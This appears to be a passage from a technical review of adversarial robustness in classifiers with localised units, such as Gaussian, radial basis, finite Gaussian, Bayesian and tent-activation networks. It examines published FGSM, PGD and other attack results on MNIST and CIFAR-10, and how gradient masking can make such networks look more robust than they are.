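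Width also affects the direction of the step. Suppose the attack starts at x = −0.01, just to the left of class A's centre. With σ = 0.8, class A's unit has a gradient of about 0.03, thousands of times larger than class B's, so the step goes left, away from both classes. After a step of 2.2, the network rejects the input instead of assigning it to the wrong class. With σ = 3, class B's gradient is still larger, and it stays larger until the starting point is about 0.81 to the left of class A's centre.

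In *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, Han and Rubinstein (2017) derived the width at which the direction flips in this way for classifiers made of Gaussian units. They also showed how an attack that follows the gradient in many steps can get stuck in the gap between classes, where the gradient is close to zero. In their two-dimensional example, a classifier with wide units and one with much narrower units both had 100% test accuracy. Two attacks reached the boundary of the wide classifier, but against the narrow one they either moved away from the boundary or took far more steps to reach it. FGSM takes only one step, so it cannot correct a bad direction, but with a good one it can jump across a gap where smaller steps would stall.

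The rejection threshold matters in the toy example because, if the network always has to name a class, the label changes at x = 1.5 for every σ. Narrower units can still help without a threshold. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers that place a Gaussian or similar unit on every training example and never reject an input, and found that narrower units increased accuracy under many-step attacks. One possible reason, suggested by the toy example, is that narrow units make the gradient less likely to point towards another class.

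These classifiers differ in training loss as well as width. On a collection of handwritten Japanese characters, with ε = 40/255 (about 0.16), a Gaussian classifier trained with a logistic loss kept 73.4% accuracy, while one trained with a squared loss kept 12.5%. Gaussian units alone therefore did not guarantee resistance. Yadav and colleagues tuned the width separately for each classifier, so the gap may come from the loss, the width or both.

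### The 2014 test on handwritten digits

Suppose a network had one black-and-white template per digit, with a Gaussian unit of the same width centred on each. If an attack started from a template and used ε below 0.5, the image would stay closer to that template than to any other, because a pixel where two templates differ has to move more than halfway between black and white to be closer to the other template's value. The network might reject the attacked image, but it could not give it the wrong label. Real handwriting starts some distance from any template, so this guarantee does not apply to it.

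Goodfellow and colleagues tested a radial basis network with no hidden layers on MNIST. Under FGSM with ε = 0.25, it misclassified 55.4% of the test images. Its average confidence on these mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean test images. The softmax classifier in the same study misclassified almost every attacked image and was more confident in its mistakes.

A confidence of 1.2% would be impossible with a softmax over ten classes, where the largest probability is at least 10%. Goodfellow and colleagues' formula for the network instead gives each class its own Gaussian probability of being present, so all the probabilities can be near zero at once.

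The low average confidence also limits how many of the mistakes could have been confident. If more than 2.4% of them had a confidence of at least one half, these alone would have pushed the average above 1.2%. Confident mistakes therefore made up at most 1.3% of all attacked images. If the network may reject images and only confident mistakes count, as under Grezes's rule, the attack's success rate would be at most 1.3% instead of 55.4%.

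A confidence threshold of one half would have removed almost all the confident mistakes. It would probably also have rejected many genuine digits, since the average confidence on clean images was only 60.6%, but the average doesn't show how many. The published results omit the average confidence for the 44.6% of attacked images that kept their correct label, so it is unclear how many of those would have passed the threshold.

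Goodfellow and colleagues called radial basis networks "naturally immune" to adversarial examples, meaning only that these networks are rarely confident when an attack fools them. Later work sometimes used the claim more broadly. *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited* (2018) cites it correctly as a claim about low confidence, then hypothesises that the same property makes such networks robust to adversarial examples.

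The radial basis network's low confidence was even clearer on random noise. It gave no class a probability above one half on any of 10,000 Gaussian noise samples, while the softmax classifier's highest class probability exceeded one half on 59.8% of them. But these samples were far from the digits, and Gaussian units are almost certain to be inactive at that distance. FGSM images start from real digits, so the result does not directly apply to them.

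The radial basis network also shared some of the weaknesses of ordinary networks. When it and a deep maxout network both misclassified adversarial examples computed for the maxout network, they predicted the same wrong digit 54.3% of the time. Random choice among the nine wrong digits would give about 11% agreement. Some of the agreement may reflect digits that look alike, but Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that the radial basis network had a strong linear component.

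Goodfellow and colleagues had reservations about using such networks more widely. Radial basis units generalise poorly because they respond only near a specific point and do not tolerate significant transformations of the input. A digit shifted by a few pixels looks the same to a person but may be far from the unit's centre. They described this as a trade-off between precision and recall. Radial basis units respond to fewer unfamiliar inputs than linear units do, but they miss many genuine variants of a class that linear units recognise.

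Depth might have helped with this, since earlier layers can learn features that tolerate such changes. But Goodfellow and colleagues tried several deeper models with quadratic units, including deep radial basis networks, and every one that resisted adversarial perturbations had a high error rate even on its training data. They attributed this to the difficulty of training such models with stochastic gradient descent, the usual optimiser, and hoped that better optimisers would remove the trade-off between resistance and accuracy.

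An attack that uses no gradients gives a separate check on the shallow design. In *Adversarial examples*, Vidnerová (2018) used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates and recombines images and keeps those that best combine resemblance to the original with the desired wrong label. The algorithm tried to make each of ten digits pass for each of the nine other classes, 90 attempts in all. It succeeded 90 times against a convolutional network and 22 times against a shallow radial basis network with 1,000 Gaussian units, which had 96% accuracy on clean test images. The lower success rate cannot be due to misleading gradients, because the search used none.

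The Gaussian shape alone is harder to credit, because the genetic algorithm succeeded 43 times against each of two support vector machines, one with Gaussian units and one with a linear decision rule. The algorithm also had no fixed limit on the perturbation, so its results are not directly comparable with those of FGSM.

### Adding localised units to deep networks

By 2018, researchers had found at least two ways around the training problem, one of which was to change how training computes the gradient. de Alfaro (2018), in *Neural Networks with Structural Resistance to Adversarial Attacks*, used deep networks of modified Gaussian units. Each unit responds to the largest scaled difference between any one pixel and the unit's centre, rather than to the sum over all pixels. The slope of an ordinary Gaussian unit can grow with the number of pixels, and this change prevents that. A four-layer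 network trained with ordinary gradients reached only 86.35% accuracy on clean MNIST digits. Accuracy rose to 96.79% when de Alfaro replaced the true derivatives in training with ones that fade more slowly.

A similar network, trained the same way, kept 94.90% accuracy under FGSM with ε = 0.3, while a ReLU network of the same size fell to 1.98%. This suggests that the 2014 trade-off was at least partly a training problem. The result is weaker evidence about robustness, because de Alfaro suspected that gradients near valid images gave the attack little information about where adversarial examples were.

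The other approach keeps an ordinary deep network and adds localised units at the end. Vidnerová and Neruda tested this in *Deep Networks with RBF Layers to Prevent Adversarial Examples* (2018). They trained a fully connected network and a convolutional network on MNIST, 30 times each. They then fed each network's ten softmax outputs into a radial basis network with random centres and retrained the combined network for three passes through the data. A larger initial value of the parameter β made the Gaussian units narrower, so their output faded faster away from their centres.

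The table gives average accuracy in per cent over the 30 runs. The brackets contain the lowest and highest results under FGSM with ε = 0.3.

| Added units | Fully connected, clean | Fully connected, FGSM | Convolutional, clean | Convolutional, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.35 | 1.95 (1.30–2.86) | 98.97 | 8.49 (3.11–16.43) |
| β = 0.01 | 97.62 | 2.56 (1.16–10.71) | 98.36 | 15.60 (10.26–28.44) |
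| β = 1 | 98.23 | 81.77 (64.18–94.06) | 98.83 | 57.09 (33.39–78.99) |
| β = 2 | 98.19 | 89.21 (66.28–94.83) | 98.85 | 74.57 (53.07–84.67) |
| β = 5 | 97.64 | 69.47 (13.01–81.95) | 98.74 | 62.35 (48.03–77.04) |
| β = 10 | 80.94 | 21.49 (2.48–65.11) | 97.86 | 64.71 (46.61–79.89) |

With β = 2, the extra layer raised the convolutional network's average accuracy under attack from 8.49% to 74.57% and barely reduced its accuracy on clean images. Very wide units (β = 0.01) helped little. Very narrow ones (β = 10) reduced the fully connected network's clean accuracy to 80.94%, which suggests that some runs trained badly.

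Accuracy under attack varied widely between runs, even with the same design and settings. For the convolutional network with β = 2, it ranged from 53.07% to 84.67%, so the worst run made about three times as many errors as the best. Clean accuracy varied by less than one percentage point across these runs. For the fully connected network with β = 5, accuracy under attack ranged from 13.01% to 81.95%. Adding Gaussian units therefore did not guarantee a particular level of resistance, and clean accuracy was of little use for identifying vulnerable runs.

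The added units also measure distance in a very restricted feature space, because their inputs are ten probabilities rather than pixels. If the earlier layers confidently classify an attacked 3 as an 8, the added units receive almost the same input as they would from a genuine 8 and cannot distinguish the two. Any protection must come from how retraining changes the earlier layers, or from how the added units change the direction of the attack and how the network responds when the earlier layers are less confident.

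Vidnerová also varied ε. As it rose from 0.2 to 0.4, the average accuracy of the convolutional network with Gaussian units fell only from 76.88% to 73.51%, while the ordinary network's fell from 33.85% to 4.34%. If the attack left many images unchanged, that would explain the Gaussian network's small drop, because increasing ε has no effect on a pixel with a zero gradient.

A test with a rejection threshold points to a different explanation. The convolutional network with Gaussian units named a class only if its output for that class was at least 0.75, and otherwise rejected the image. It classified 95.39% of clean images correctly and rejected 4.25%. On adversarial images, it was correct on 1.32%, rejected 92.46% and named a wrong class for 6.22%. If the attack had left most of the images unchanged, the network would have kept its high confidence on most of them. The attack must have changed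 them enough to lower the network's outputs, though probably not enough to give another class the highest output, if this network was typical of those in the accuracy tests.

The ordinary convolutional network, with the same threshold, was correct on 11.45% of the adversarial images, rejected 47.22% and misclassified 41.34%. The Gaussian units reduced these confident errors to 6.22%, but also reduced correct answers. Raising the threshold to 0.9 cut confident errors further, to 1.70%, but the network then rejected 10.57% of clean images.

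## Resistance that depends on the size of the perturbation

A network that resists large perturbations can still fail on small ones. Grezes tested finite Gaussian networks on MNIST over a wide range of perturbation sizes (ε) and found that some of them misclassified slightly altered digits but rejected heavily altered ones. A Bayesian network, which combines the predictions of many sampled sets of weights, instead classified slightly altered digits well but made confident errors on heavily altered ones.

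### Four networks under FGSM

Grezes trained an ordinary network with two 64-unit layers for 50 passes through the data, then derived three finite Gaussian networks from it. The converted network had Gaussian factors with σ = 10 and no further training. The briefly retrained network had one more pass with a negligible penalty on σ², and the long-retrained network had 100 more with a very large penalty. All four networks classified at least 97% of the 10,000 test images correctly. Grezes then applied FGSM to the test images and counted an attack as successful only if the network gave a wrong label with a confidence above 0.5.

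The ordinary network was vulnerable at every ε. At small ε, the converted and briefly retrained networks were about as vulnerable as the ordinary one, but above a certain ε no attack on them succeeded. The long-retrained network resisted every attack, even when no pixel changed by more than one grey level. Wherever the attacks failed completely, the finite Gaussian networks' outputs for all ten digits were zero.

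In the two-class example, wide units also led to errors after a short step and rejection after a long one. Conversion preserves the ordinary network's behaviour on real digits, so it unsurprisingly also preserves that behaviour on inputs very close to them, including adversarial examples.

Grezes also mapped the predictions around individual test images. Each map shows a two-dimensional slice of the 784-dimensional image space, whose axes are the FGSM direction and a random direction perpendicular to it. Around a handwritten 3, the ordinary network's map has borders with other digits, and the FGSM perturbation crosses one of them into the region for 5. The converted network has the same borders, but its confidence fades with distance from the image. The long-retrained network makes no prediction anywhere on the slice except at the image.

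### The scale of ε

The largest ε in these experiments is 3.246, which would make no sense for pixels between 0 and 1. MNIST images are commonly prepared by subtracting the average brightness (0.1307) from every pixel and dividing by the standard deviation (0.3081). This makes the distance from black to white 1/0.3081 = 3.246, the same as the largest ε. If every ε in the thesis uses this scale, the values convert as follows.

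| ε after normalisation | ε on the 0–1 scale | Grey levels | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.013 | 0.004 | 1 | smallest ε tested |
| 0.06 | 0.018 | about 5 | converted network begins to differ from the ordinary one |
| 0.152 | 0.047 | about 12 | no successful attack on the Bayesian network up to here |
| 0.97 | 0.3 | about 77 | common choice in other MNIST studies |
| 3.246 | 1 | 255 | largest ε tested |

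Grezes describes 0.152 as 1/32 of the pixel range, but it is about 1/21. One thirty-second would be 0.101.

The converted network starts to differ from the ordinary one at a perturbation about a sixteenth of the ε = 0.3 that other MNIST studies commonly use. Testing only at ε = 0.3 could therefore have missed the range in which the converted network fails and made it look as robust as the long-retrained one.

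### Which network the attack targeted

Grezes states that the attack on the Bayesian network was transferred from the corresponding ordinary network, whose gradients FGSM used. The thesis is less explicit about the finite Gaussian networks. It mentions transfer only in the Bayesian test and lists the transferability of attacks as future work on finite Gaussian neurons, which suggests that FGSM used these networks' own gradients. But the sample images in the thesis come from an attack on the ordinary network, so only the experiment's code could show which gradients were used.

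The long-retrained network would have kept its confident, correct labels if the images had not changed. Its output fell to zero, so the attack did change the images, whichever gradients it used.

### The Bayesian network's opposite pattern

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. Training combines a prior, which describes how plausible different weights are before any data, with evidence from the training images to produce a posterior. To classify an image, the network draws many sets of weights from the posterior and combines their predictions. The sampled networks may agree on familiar inputs but disagree on unfamiliar ones, and this disagreement lowers the combined confidence.

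Grezes used the same two layers of 64 units, but the Bayesian network needed about 5,000 passes through the data to reach 97% test accuracy. Grezes drew 100 sets of weights for each image. Rejecting every image for which no digit had a median probability above 0.2 excluded about 2% of clean test images, and the network classified 98% of the rest correctly.

No transferred attack succeeded until ε exceeded 0.152. At the largest ε, the Bayesian network still classified many of the attacked images with high confidence, whereas the finite Gaussian networks output only zeros.

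Grezes concludes that finite Gaussian networks and the Bayesian network resist FGSM through different mechanisms. This is plausible at large ε, because averaging ordinary networks does not make activations fade with distance. The difference at small ε is harder to interpret, because the attacks on the Bayesian network were tailored to a different network, while those on the finite Gaussian networks were probably tailored to the networks being attacked. An attack on the Bayesian network's combined prediction might have succeeded at a smaller ε.

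Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks Against Different Types of Attacks*, also relied on transferred attacks. They attacked an ordinary network and found that a Bayesian one was significantly more robust to the resulting images. They needed to make only the final classifier Bayesian, not the feature extractor. This robustness is useful against an attacker who cannot access the Bayesian network, but they did not test white-box attacks.

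### How averaging could cancel the gradient

*Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) gives a theoretical reason to expect resistance even to white-box attacks. The proof assumes unlimited training data, very large networks, a prior that favours no particular solution, and real inputs that lie on a smooth surface, which may have fewer dimensions than the input space.

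Once training is complete, every sampled network has zero loss everywhere on this surface, so the loss has no slope along the surface but may still have one perpendicular to it. Carbone and colleagues proved that for every network with such a slope, another network gives the same outputs on the surface and has the opposite slope. Both fit any training data equally well, so they are equally probable, and their slopes cancel in the average.

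In a simplified example with two classes, all real inputs lie on the line x₂ = 0. The correct class's raw output exceeds the other's by 2 + 3x₂ in one sampled network and by 2 − 3x₂ in a second. On the line, both networks give the correct class a probability of 88%. An attacker could fool either network alone by moving x₂ in the right direction, but the two directions are opposite, so the average gradient is zero.

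A zero gradient does not rule out adversarial examples. If the lead were 2 − 3x₂² in every sampled network, the gradient on the line would also be zero. But at x₂ = 1 the lead would be −1, and every network would give the wrong class a probability of 73%. An attack that relied on the gradient at the starting point would miss this error, which could be found by trying points away from the line.

Carbone and colleagues claim protection only against gradient-based attacks. They acknowledge that real networks never reach the limit in their proof and that there is no rigorous way to test how close a given network is to it. They also acknowledge that FGSM could still exploit a tiny average gradient.

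To test the idea, they trained Bayesian networks on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format. They trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which draws samples that approach the true posterior but needs a lot of computation, and with variational inference, which fits a simpler approximation. They attacked 500 images with ε = 0.1, using the gradient averaged over 250 sampled networks. For comparison, they also ran a random attack, which added or subtracted ε at each pixel. The table gives the remaining accuracy in per cent.

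| Network | Random signs | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 85.0 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| MNIST, variational inference | 95.6 | 93.6 | 93.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, variational inference | 74.4 | 83.4 | 91.6 |

In three of the four rows, random signs did more damage than either gradient attack. Carbone and colleagues took this as confirmation that vanishing gradients had made FGSM and PGD ineffective. The result also means that the gradient attacks overstated the networks' robustness. In the first row, random signs left 15% of the images misclassified, so accuracy under the worst allowed perturbation can be at most 85%, although accuracy under PGD was 97%.

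*On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022), a follow-up by the same group, found that Bayesian networks were also more robust than ordinary ones to attacks that use no gradients.

### The 2024 re-evaluation

In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) examined the code behind both papers and found that three problems had weakened the attacks. They did not dispute the theory.

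One was that the code averaged the sampled networks' separate loss gradients, whereas a stronger attack averages their predictions and then computes the gradient of the resulting loss. Suppose there are two classes, and one sampled network gives the correct class a probability of 99.9% while another gives it 1%. Averaging the gradients gives 990 times as much weight to a change in the second network's raw outputs as to the same change in the first's, although the second network is already wrong. The stronger attack reduces this ratio to about 10, so its step does more to fool the first network, which is still right.

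The code also applied the softmax twice. With ten classes, the second softmax confines the loss to between 1.46 and 2.46, whereas with a single softmax it can rise from zero without limit. Finally, the networks' raw outputs were so large that the computed gradient was zero for a large fraction of the images, much as in defensive distillation.

Feng and colleagues corrected the attack and scaled down the networks' raw outputs while computing it, then tested the resulting images on the original networks. On MNIST, the accuracy of the network trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo fell to 11.62% under FGSM and 2.19% under 40 steps of PGD. The variational network's accuracy was 51.45% under FGSM and 0.07% under PGD.

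These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the corrected attack used ε = 0.3 instead of 0.1. The larger perturbation must account for some of the fall in accuracy. The results show that both networks have adversarial examples for nearly every image at ε = 0.3, but they do not show how much accuracy the networks would keep at 0.1.

Feng and colleagues also trained their own networks, which allows a fairer comparison between Bayesian and ordinary designs. Besides Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, they used Monte Carlo dropout, which samples networks by switching off random units, and two kinds of variational inference. One kind approximates the distribution of the weights, and the other approximates the distribution of the functions that the weights produce. This table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of small convolutional networks tested on MNIST with ε = 0.3.

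| Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 99.26 | 21.44 | 0.57 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 99.39 | 10.19 | 0.52 |
| Variational, weights | 99.21 | 2.60 | 0.64 |
| Variational, functions | 99.27 | 41.94 | 0.60 |
| Ordinary | 99.34 | 37.18 | 1.10 |

Under FGSM, the five networks appear to differ greatly in robustness, with one Bayesian network slightly ahead of the ordinary network and the other three behind it. PGD reduces the accuracy of all five to about 1% or less. Feng and colleagues found no significant difference between Bayesian and ordinary networks at smaller ε either.

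A Bayesian network could still be useful if it were uncertain about the images that fooled it. To test this, Feng and colleagues mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images, removed the most uncertain ones step by step and averaged the accuracy on those that remained. If every attack causes an error, removing all the attacked images first gives 87.5%, removing images at random gives 50%, and removing all the clean images first gives 12.5%.

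Under FGSM, the four Bayesian networks scored between 75.0% and 88.5% on MNIST. The highest score is above 87.5% because FGSM did not fool that network on every image. The researchers then designed a two-stage version of PGD that first causes a misclassification and then reduces the network's uncertainty about it. This lowered the scores of the three approximate methods to between 17.5% and 27.3%, so these networks mostly rejected clean digits and kept attacked ones. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo scored 60.2% on MNIST, still better than chance, but only 41.3% on Fashion-MNIST.

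The same weakness affects inputs that contain no digit. Feng and colleagues tested the MNIST networks on a set of digits and pictures of clothing, using PGD to make the networks more certain about the clothing. On the same kind of measure, the scores fell from about 84% to between 15% and 47%. With three of the four methods, the networks rejected most of the digits before the clothing.

Later work gives no reason to treat Bayesian networks as inherently robust. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) describes attacks that need only samples of the network's predictions. Small perturbations distorted the uncertainty of variational networks and severely impaired their detection of out-of-domain inputs. The defence in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) trains Bayesian networks on attacked data as well as using averaging.

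The choice of prior may make some difference. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) compares several priors on a small breast-cancer dataset and reports the most unsafe outcomes for a Gaussian prior, which is a bell curve over the weights and does not make the units localised. The test applied FGSM to each of 100 sampled networks and then combined the outcomes, so it does not measure how robust the averaged prediction is to a stronger attack.

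These results show that an attacker with access to the network would probably be much more successful than one using transferred attacks. None of the results directly contradicts the resistance to transferred attacks that Grezes observed at small ε, and Feng and colleagues list transferred attacks on Bayesian networks as an open question.

### Why one grey level might cause rejection

Grezes does not explain why the long-retrained network classifies new handwritten digits with high confidence but rejects those same digits after a change of at most one grey level per pixel.

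Such a change is tiny in Euclidean distance. Altering all 784 pixels by one level moves an image by 0.11 on the 0–1 scale. A new digit that differed from the nearest training image in only 20 pixels, each black in one image and white in the other, would be 4.5 away, about 40 times as far. If a network simply rejected everything beyond some distance from its training images, reducing that distance would exclude the new digit long before the altered one.

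Narrow units in the first layer cannot explain the result by themselves. If a unit's Gaussian factor is 0.5 for some digit, a one-level change can reduce it to 0.01 only if the digit lies within 0.07 of the unit's centre. The first layer has only 64 units, so their centres cannot be that close to thousands of different digits. However, later layers might magnify a small change because they also have Gaussian factors.

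The direction of the change may matter more than its size. Pixels near the edge of an MNIST image are almost always black, in both the training data and new digits, but FGSM can alter them. If the network had become very sensitive to these pixels, it could accept unfamiliar handwriting on a clean background but reject a familiar digit whose background was slightly altered.

One of the maps fits this explanation. Grezes moved in a straight line from an image of an 8 to an image of a 4, so pixels that are black in both images stay black along the line. The converted and long-retrained networks both predicted some digit at every point on this line. They rarely predicted any digit a short distance from the line in a random direction, where the background is no longer uniformly black.

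The formulas in the thesis are hard to reconcile with the results, so they do not resolve the puzzle. After normalisation, the squared distance of an MNIST image from the origin averages about 784. If a converted unit's centre is close to the origin, σ = 10 gives a typical digit a Gaussian factor of exp(−784/100), or 0.0004, which would reduce the unit's output almost to zero. Yet Grezes reports that conversion left the network's behaviour on digits unchanged. Another formula in the thesis omits the square on the distance, which makes the factor exp(−28/100), or 0.76.

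The penalty in the long retraining, 10σ² per unit, is just as puzzling. A single unit with σ = 10 adds 1,000 to the loss, whereas assigning all ten digits equal probability gives a loss of only 2.3. A unit's penalty would be under 2.3 only if its σ were below 0.48. With the squared formula, its factor would then round to zero in 32-bit arithmetic for any input more than 4.9 from its centre. Turning three pixels from black to white moves a normalised image farther than that, so a first layer of such units could hardly recognise 97% of new digits. The code may compute the factor or the penalty differently from the printed formulas, so it would be premature to use those formulas to explain the results.

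A few simple tests could narrow down the possibilities. Running Carbone and colleagues' random attack at a strength of one grey level would show whether the network rejects any slight change or only those that follow the gradient. If it rejected random changes too, ordinary camera noise could be enough to make it fail. Altering only the background, and then only the pen strokes, would test whether the black pixels are responsible. Handwritten letters, which Grezes gave to the other three networks but not to this one, would also test this.

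Recording the largest Gaussian factor in each layer, before and after the change, would show where the rejection begins. Testing perturbations smaller than one grey level would also help, because the network's confidence has to fall from nearly 1 to 0.1 somewhere in that range, and the network may give confident wrong answers before it does.

The attacked images are also worth checking for clipping errors. In an earlier study of Bayesian networks, Feng and colleagues found code that clipped noisy images to values between 0 and 1 although their pixels ran up to 255, which erased most of the picture. If an attack clipped normalised MNIST images to the same range, every black pixel would rise from −0.42 to 0, a change of about 33 grey levels, however small ε was. Nothing in the thesis suggests such an error, but subtracting each original image from its attacked version would show whether it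 occurred.

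## Hidden gradients: failed attacks and remaining adversarial examples

A failed attack is good evidence of robustness only if the attack would have found an adversarial example if one existed. Gradient attacks often don't meet this condition on localised networks, because a unit that outputs zero usually also has zero slope, which leaves the attack no gradient to follow. The fourth premise, that few adversarial examples remain once gradient attacks fail, therefore needs evidence from other kinds of attack. Several published tests of localised networks include such attacks, and their results mostly count against the premise.

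### Gradient masking

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use the term gradient masking for defences that leave a network without useful gradients for constructing adversarial examples. The gradient may be zero, change at random from one computation to the next, or point in a direction that raises the loss only a little. Adversarial examples can still exist in all three cases. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences, presented at a 2018 machine-learning conference, whose designers had claimed resistance to white-box attacks. Seven relied on masking, and new attacks that worked around it defeated six of them completely and one partially.

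The defence in *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness* (Tuna, Catak and Eskil, 2022) works almost entirely by masking gradients. It passes each raw output through an S-shaped function, such as the sigmoid, which flattens out near 0 and 1. During training it first divides the raw outputs by a large number, the temperature, and it drops this division afterwards. With a temperature of 20, a raw output of 60 enters the sigmoid as 3 during training, where the slope is 0.045. After training it enters as 60, so the sigmoid's output rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic and the computed slope is zero.

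Tuna and colleagues intend the gradient to vanish in this way. But dividing all the raw outputs by the same number doesn't change which one is largest. Rounding aside, the network therefore assigns every image to the same class with or without the temperature, and both versions have the same adversarial examples. An attacker can put the temperature back, compute a useful gradient and try the resulting images on the defended network.

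### Warning signs and a bounded response

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make a researcher suspect masking:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an attack with many steps.
- A transferred attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some images.
- Random search finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
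- Raising ε does not raise the success rate.

Each of these results is odd because the attacker with more information or more freedom could have copied the other attacker. For example, someone with the target's weights can still use an image computed on a different network, so a white-box attack that does worse than a transferred one has failed to find some of the adversarial examples that exist.

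A network with one input can produce all five. Let class A's output be max(0, 1 − x²) and class B's be max(0, 1 − (x − 3)²). The network is active for A between −1 and 1 and for B between 2 and 4, and it rejects everything else. The attacks in this table start from x = 0.1, which the network correctly assigns to A. The transferred attack uses the gradients of an ordinary network whose loss keeps increasing as x increases.

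| Attack | ε = 2.2 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | reaches 2.3, wrong class | reaches 5.1, rejected |
| PGD in steps of 0.2 | stops at 1.1, rejected | stops at 1.1, rejected |
| Transferred PGD | reaches 2.3, wrong class | reaches 5.1, rejected |
| Random search | wrong class on 7% of tries | wrong class on 20% of tries |

PGD moves out of A's region and stops at 1.1, where both slopes are zero, however large ε is. FGSM steps over the gap. The transferred attack also crosses it, because the ordinary network's gradient does not vanish there. With ε = 5, FGSM and the transferred attack both overshoot B's region, although the point 2.3 is still within the allowed range.

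Between Gaussian units, projected gradient descent (PGD) stalls only where numerical rounding reduces the gradient to zero. It can also follow the gradient to a point where every output is low and no class is close.

In Grezes's thesis, FGSM fooled the converted and briefly retrained finite Gaussian networks at small ε and failed completely at large ε. But every perturbation allowed at a small ε is also allowed at a larger one, so the number of images with an adversarial example cannot fall as ε rises. FGSM found none at large ε because its step has a fixed length. The count at small ε is therefore the better estimate of these networks' vulnerability at both values of ε. This argument gives no such estimate for the long-retrained network, which FGSM did not fool at any ε.

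Athalye and colleagues reason that no classifier can withstand an attacker who may change an image in any way. This remains true when the network can reject inputs and only confident errors count, because the attacker can replace a 3 with a genuine 8 that the network accepts. A thorough search without a limit on the perturbation should therefore approach 100% success, and its failure is suspicious. FGSM with an enormous ε only pushes every pixel as far as it will go, which is not a thorough search. The resulting image resembles no digit, and the designer wants the network to reject it. FGSM can therefore fail at ε = 1 even when nothing is wrong with the gradient.

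The list cannot rule out masking, because some cases show none of the five signs. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) make this point in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, objecting that researchers had begun to treat the signs as a sufficient test. A sign can also appear when the defence is not at fault, since an attack with badly chosen settings can produce the same result on an ordinary network.

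### The tent results

Rozsa and Boult claimed a new state of the art for tent activations, which output zero once a unit's weighted sum leaves an interval. They used six white-box attacks from a public toolbox, mostly with its default settings. On MNIST, FGSM and PGD could change each pixel by up to 0.3, and PGD took up to 100 steps of 0.1. Two other attacks, DeepFool and the Euclidean version of Carlini-Wagner, had no limit on the change to a pixel. DeepFool repeatedly treats the network as linear around the current image and moves to the nearest boundary that this approximation predicts.

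The table gives accuracy in per cent. A higher decay puts more pressure on the tents to narrow. The transferred images came from the ordinary network in the first row, which has the same architecture and training data as the others.

| MNIST network | Clean | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner, Euclidean | Transferred FGSM | Transferred PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.50 | 11.82 | 0.39 | 7.49 | 5.82 | – | – |
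| Trained on PGD images | 99.36 | 96.13 | 91.46 | 2.09 | 85.17 | 97.86 | 98.57 |
| Tents, no decay | 99.29 | 68.13 | 2.39 | 11.78 | 41.25 | 70.23 | 72.25 |
| Tents, decay 0.10 | 99.15 | 80.34 | 75.20 | 88.57 | 94.81 | 70.94 | 79.95 |
| Tents, decay 0.12 | 99.20 | 87.56 | 88.37 | 92.92 | 95.81 | 73.90 | 83.88 |
| Tents, decay 0.14 | 98.95 | 64.05 | 67.59 | 95.02 | 94.90 | – | – |

The main result is an average over the six attacks, which is 91.8% for tents with decay 0.12 and 76.8% for the network trained on PGD images. DeepFool accounts for the whole difference, since without it the averages are 91.6% for the tents and 91.8% for the other network. An average is also the wrong summary of robustness, because an attacker can choose whichever attack works best.

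At decay 0.12, the clearest sign of hidden gradients is that transferred attacks reduced the tent network's accuracy more than white-box attacks did. FGSM images computed on the ordinary network reduced it to 73.90%, while white-box FGSM, which uses the tent network's own gradients, left it at 87.56%, a difference of 1,366 test images. Transferred PGD also did more damage than white-box PGD. Against the network trained on PGD images, the white-box versions of both attacks were stronger, as expected.

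PGD was also weaker than FGSM on the same tent network, by 0.81 percentage points. A gap this small would prove little by itself, but PGD's 100 steps should have helped a great deal, as they did against the ordinary network and against tents without decay. At decay 0.14, the gap grows to 3.54 points.

Unlimited attacks should have succeeded on nearly every image, since the network could not reject any in this test. Yet 92.92% of the images were still correctly classified after DeepFool, and 95.81% after Carlini-Wagner. The Carlini-Wagner result is weaker evidence, because the same attack also left 85.17% correctly classified by the network trained on PGD images. It may have stopped too early with the toolbox's default settings. That explanation doesn't fit DeepFool, which reduced the PGD-trained network's accuracy to 2.09%.

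Narrowing the tents by raising the decay from zero to 0.12 also increased accuracy under white-box PGD by 86 points, but under transferred FGSM by less than 4. If the adversarial examples themselves had disappeared, we would expect a larger gain against transferred images too. A simpler explanation is that narrower tents leave more units with zero slope, and that the slope of the remaining units is valid over a shorter distance. A tent's slope also changes sign at its peak, so a PGD step of 0.1 per pixel can carry a unit over the peak and down the other side.

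On CIFAR-10, Rozsa and Boult lowered ε to 0.032, about eight grey levels. These are the results for the larger of their two architectures.

| CIFAR-10 network | Clean | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner, Euclidean | Transferred FGSM | Transferred PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.58 | 42.37 | 2.98 | 25.52 | 3.58 | – | – |
| Trained on PGD images | 86.72 | 64.95 | 51.56 | 9.78 | 17.91 | 85.03 | 85.86 |
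| Tents, decay 0.002 | 87.52 | 77.22 | 54.73 | 69.62 | 12.44 | 73.26 | 80.72 |
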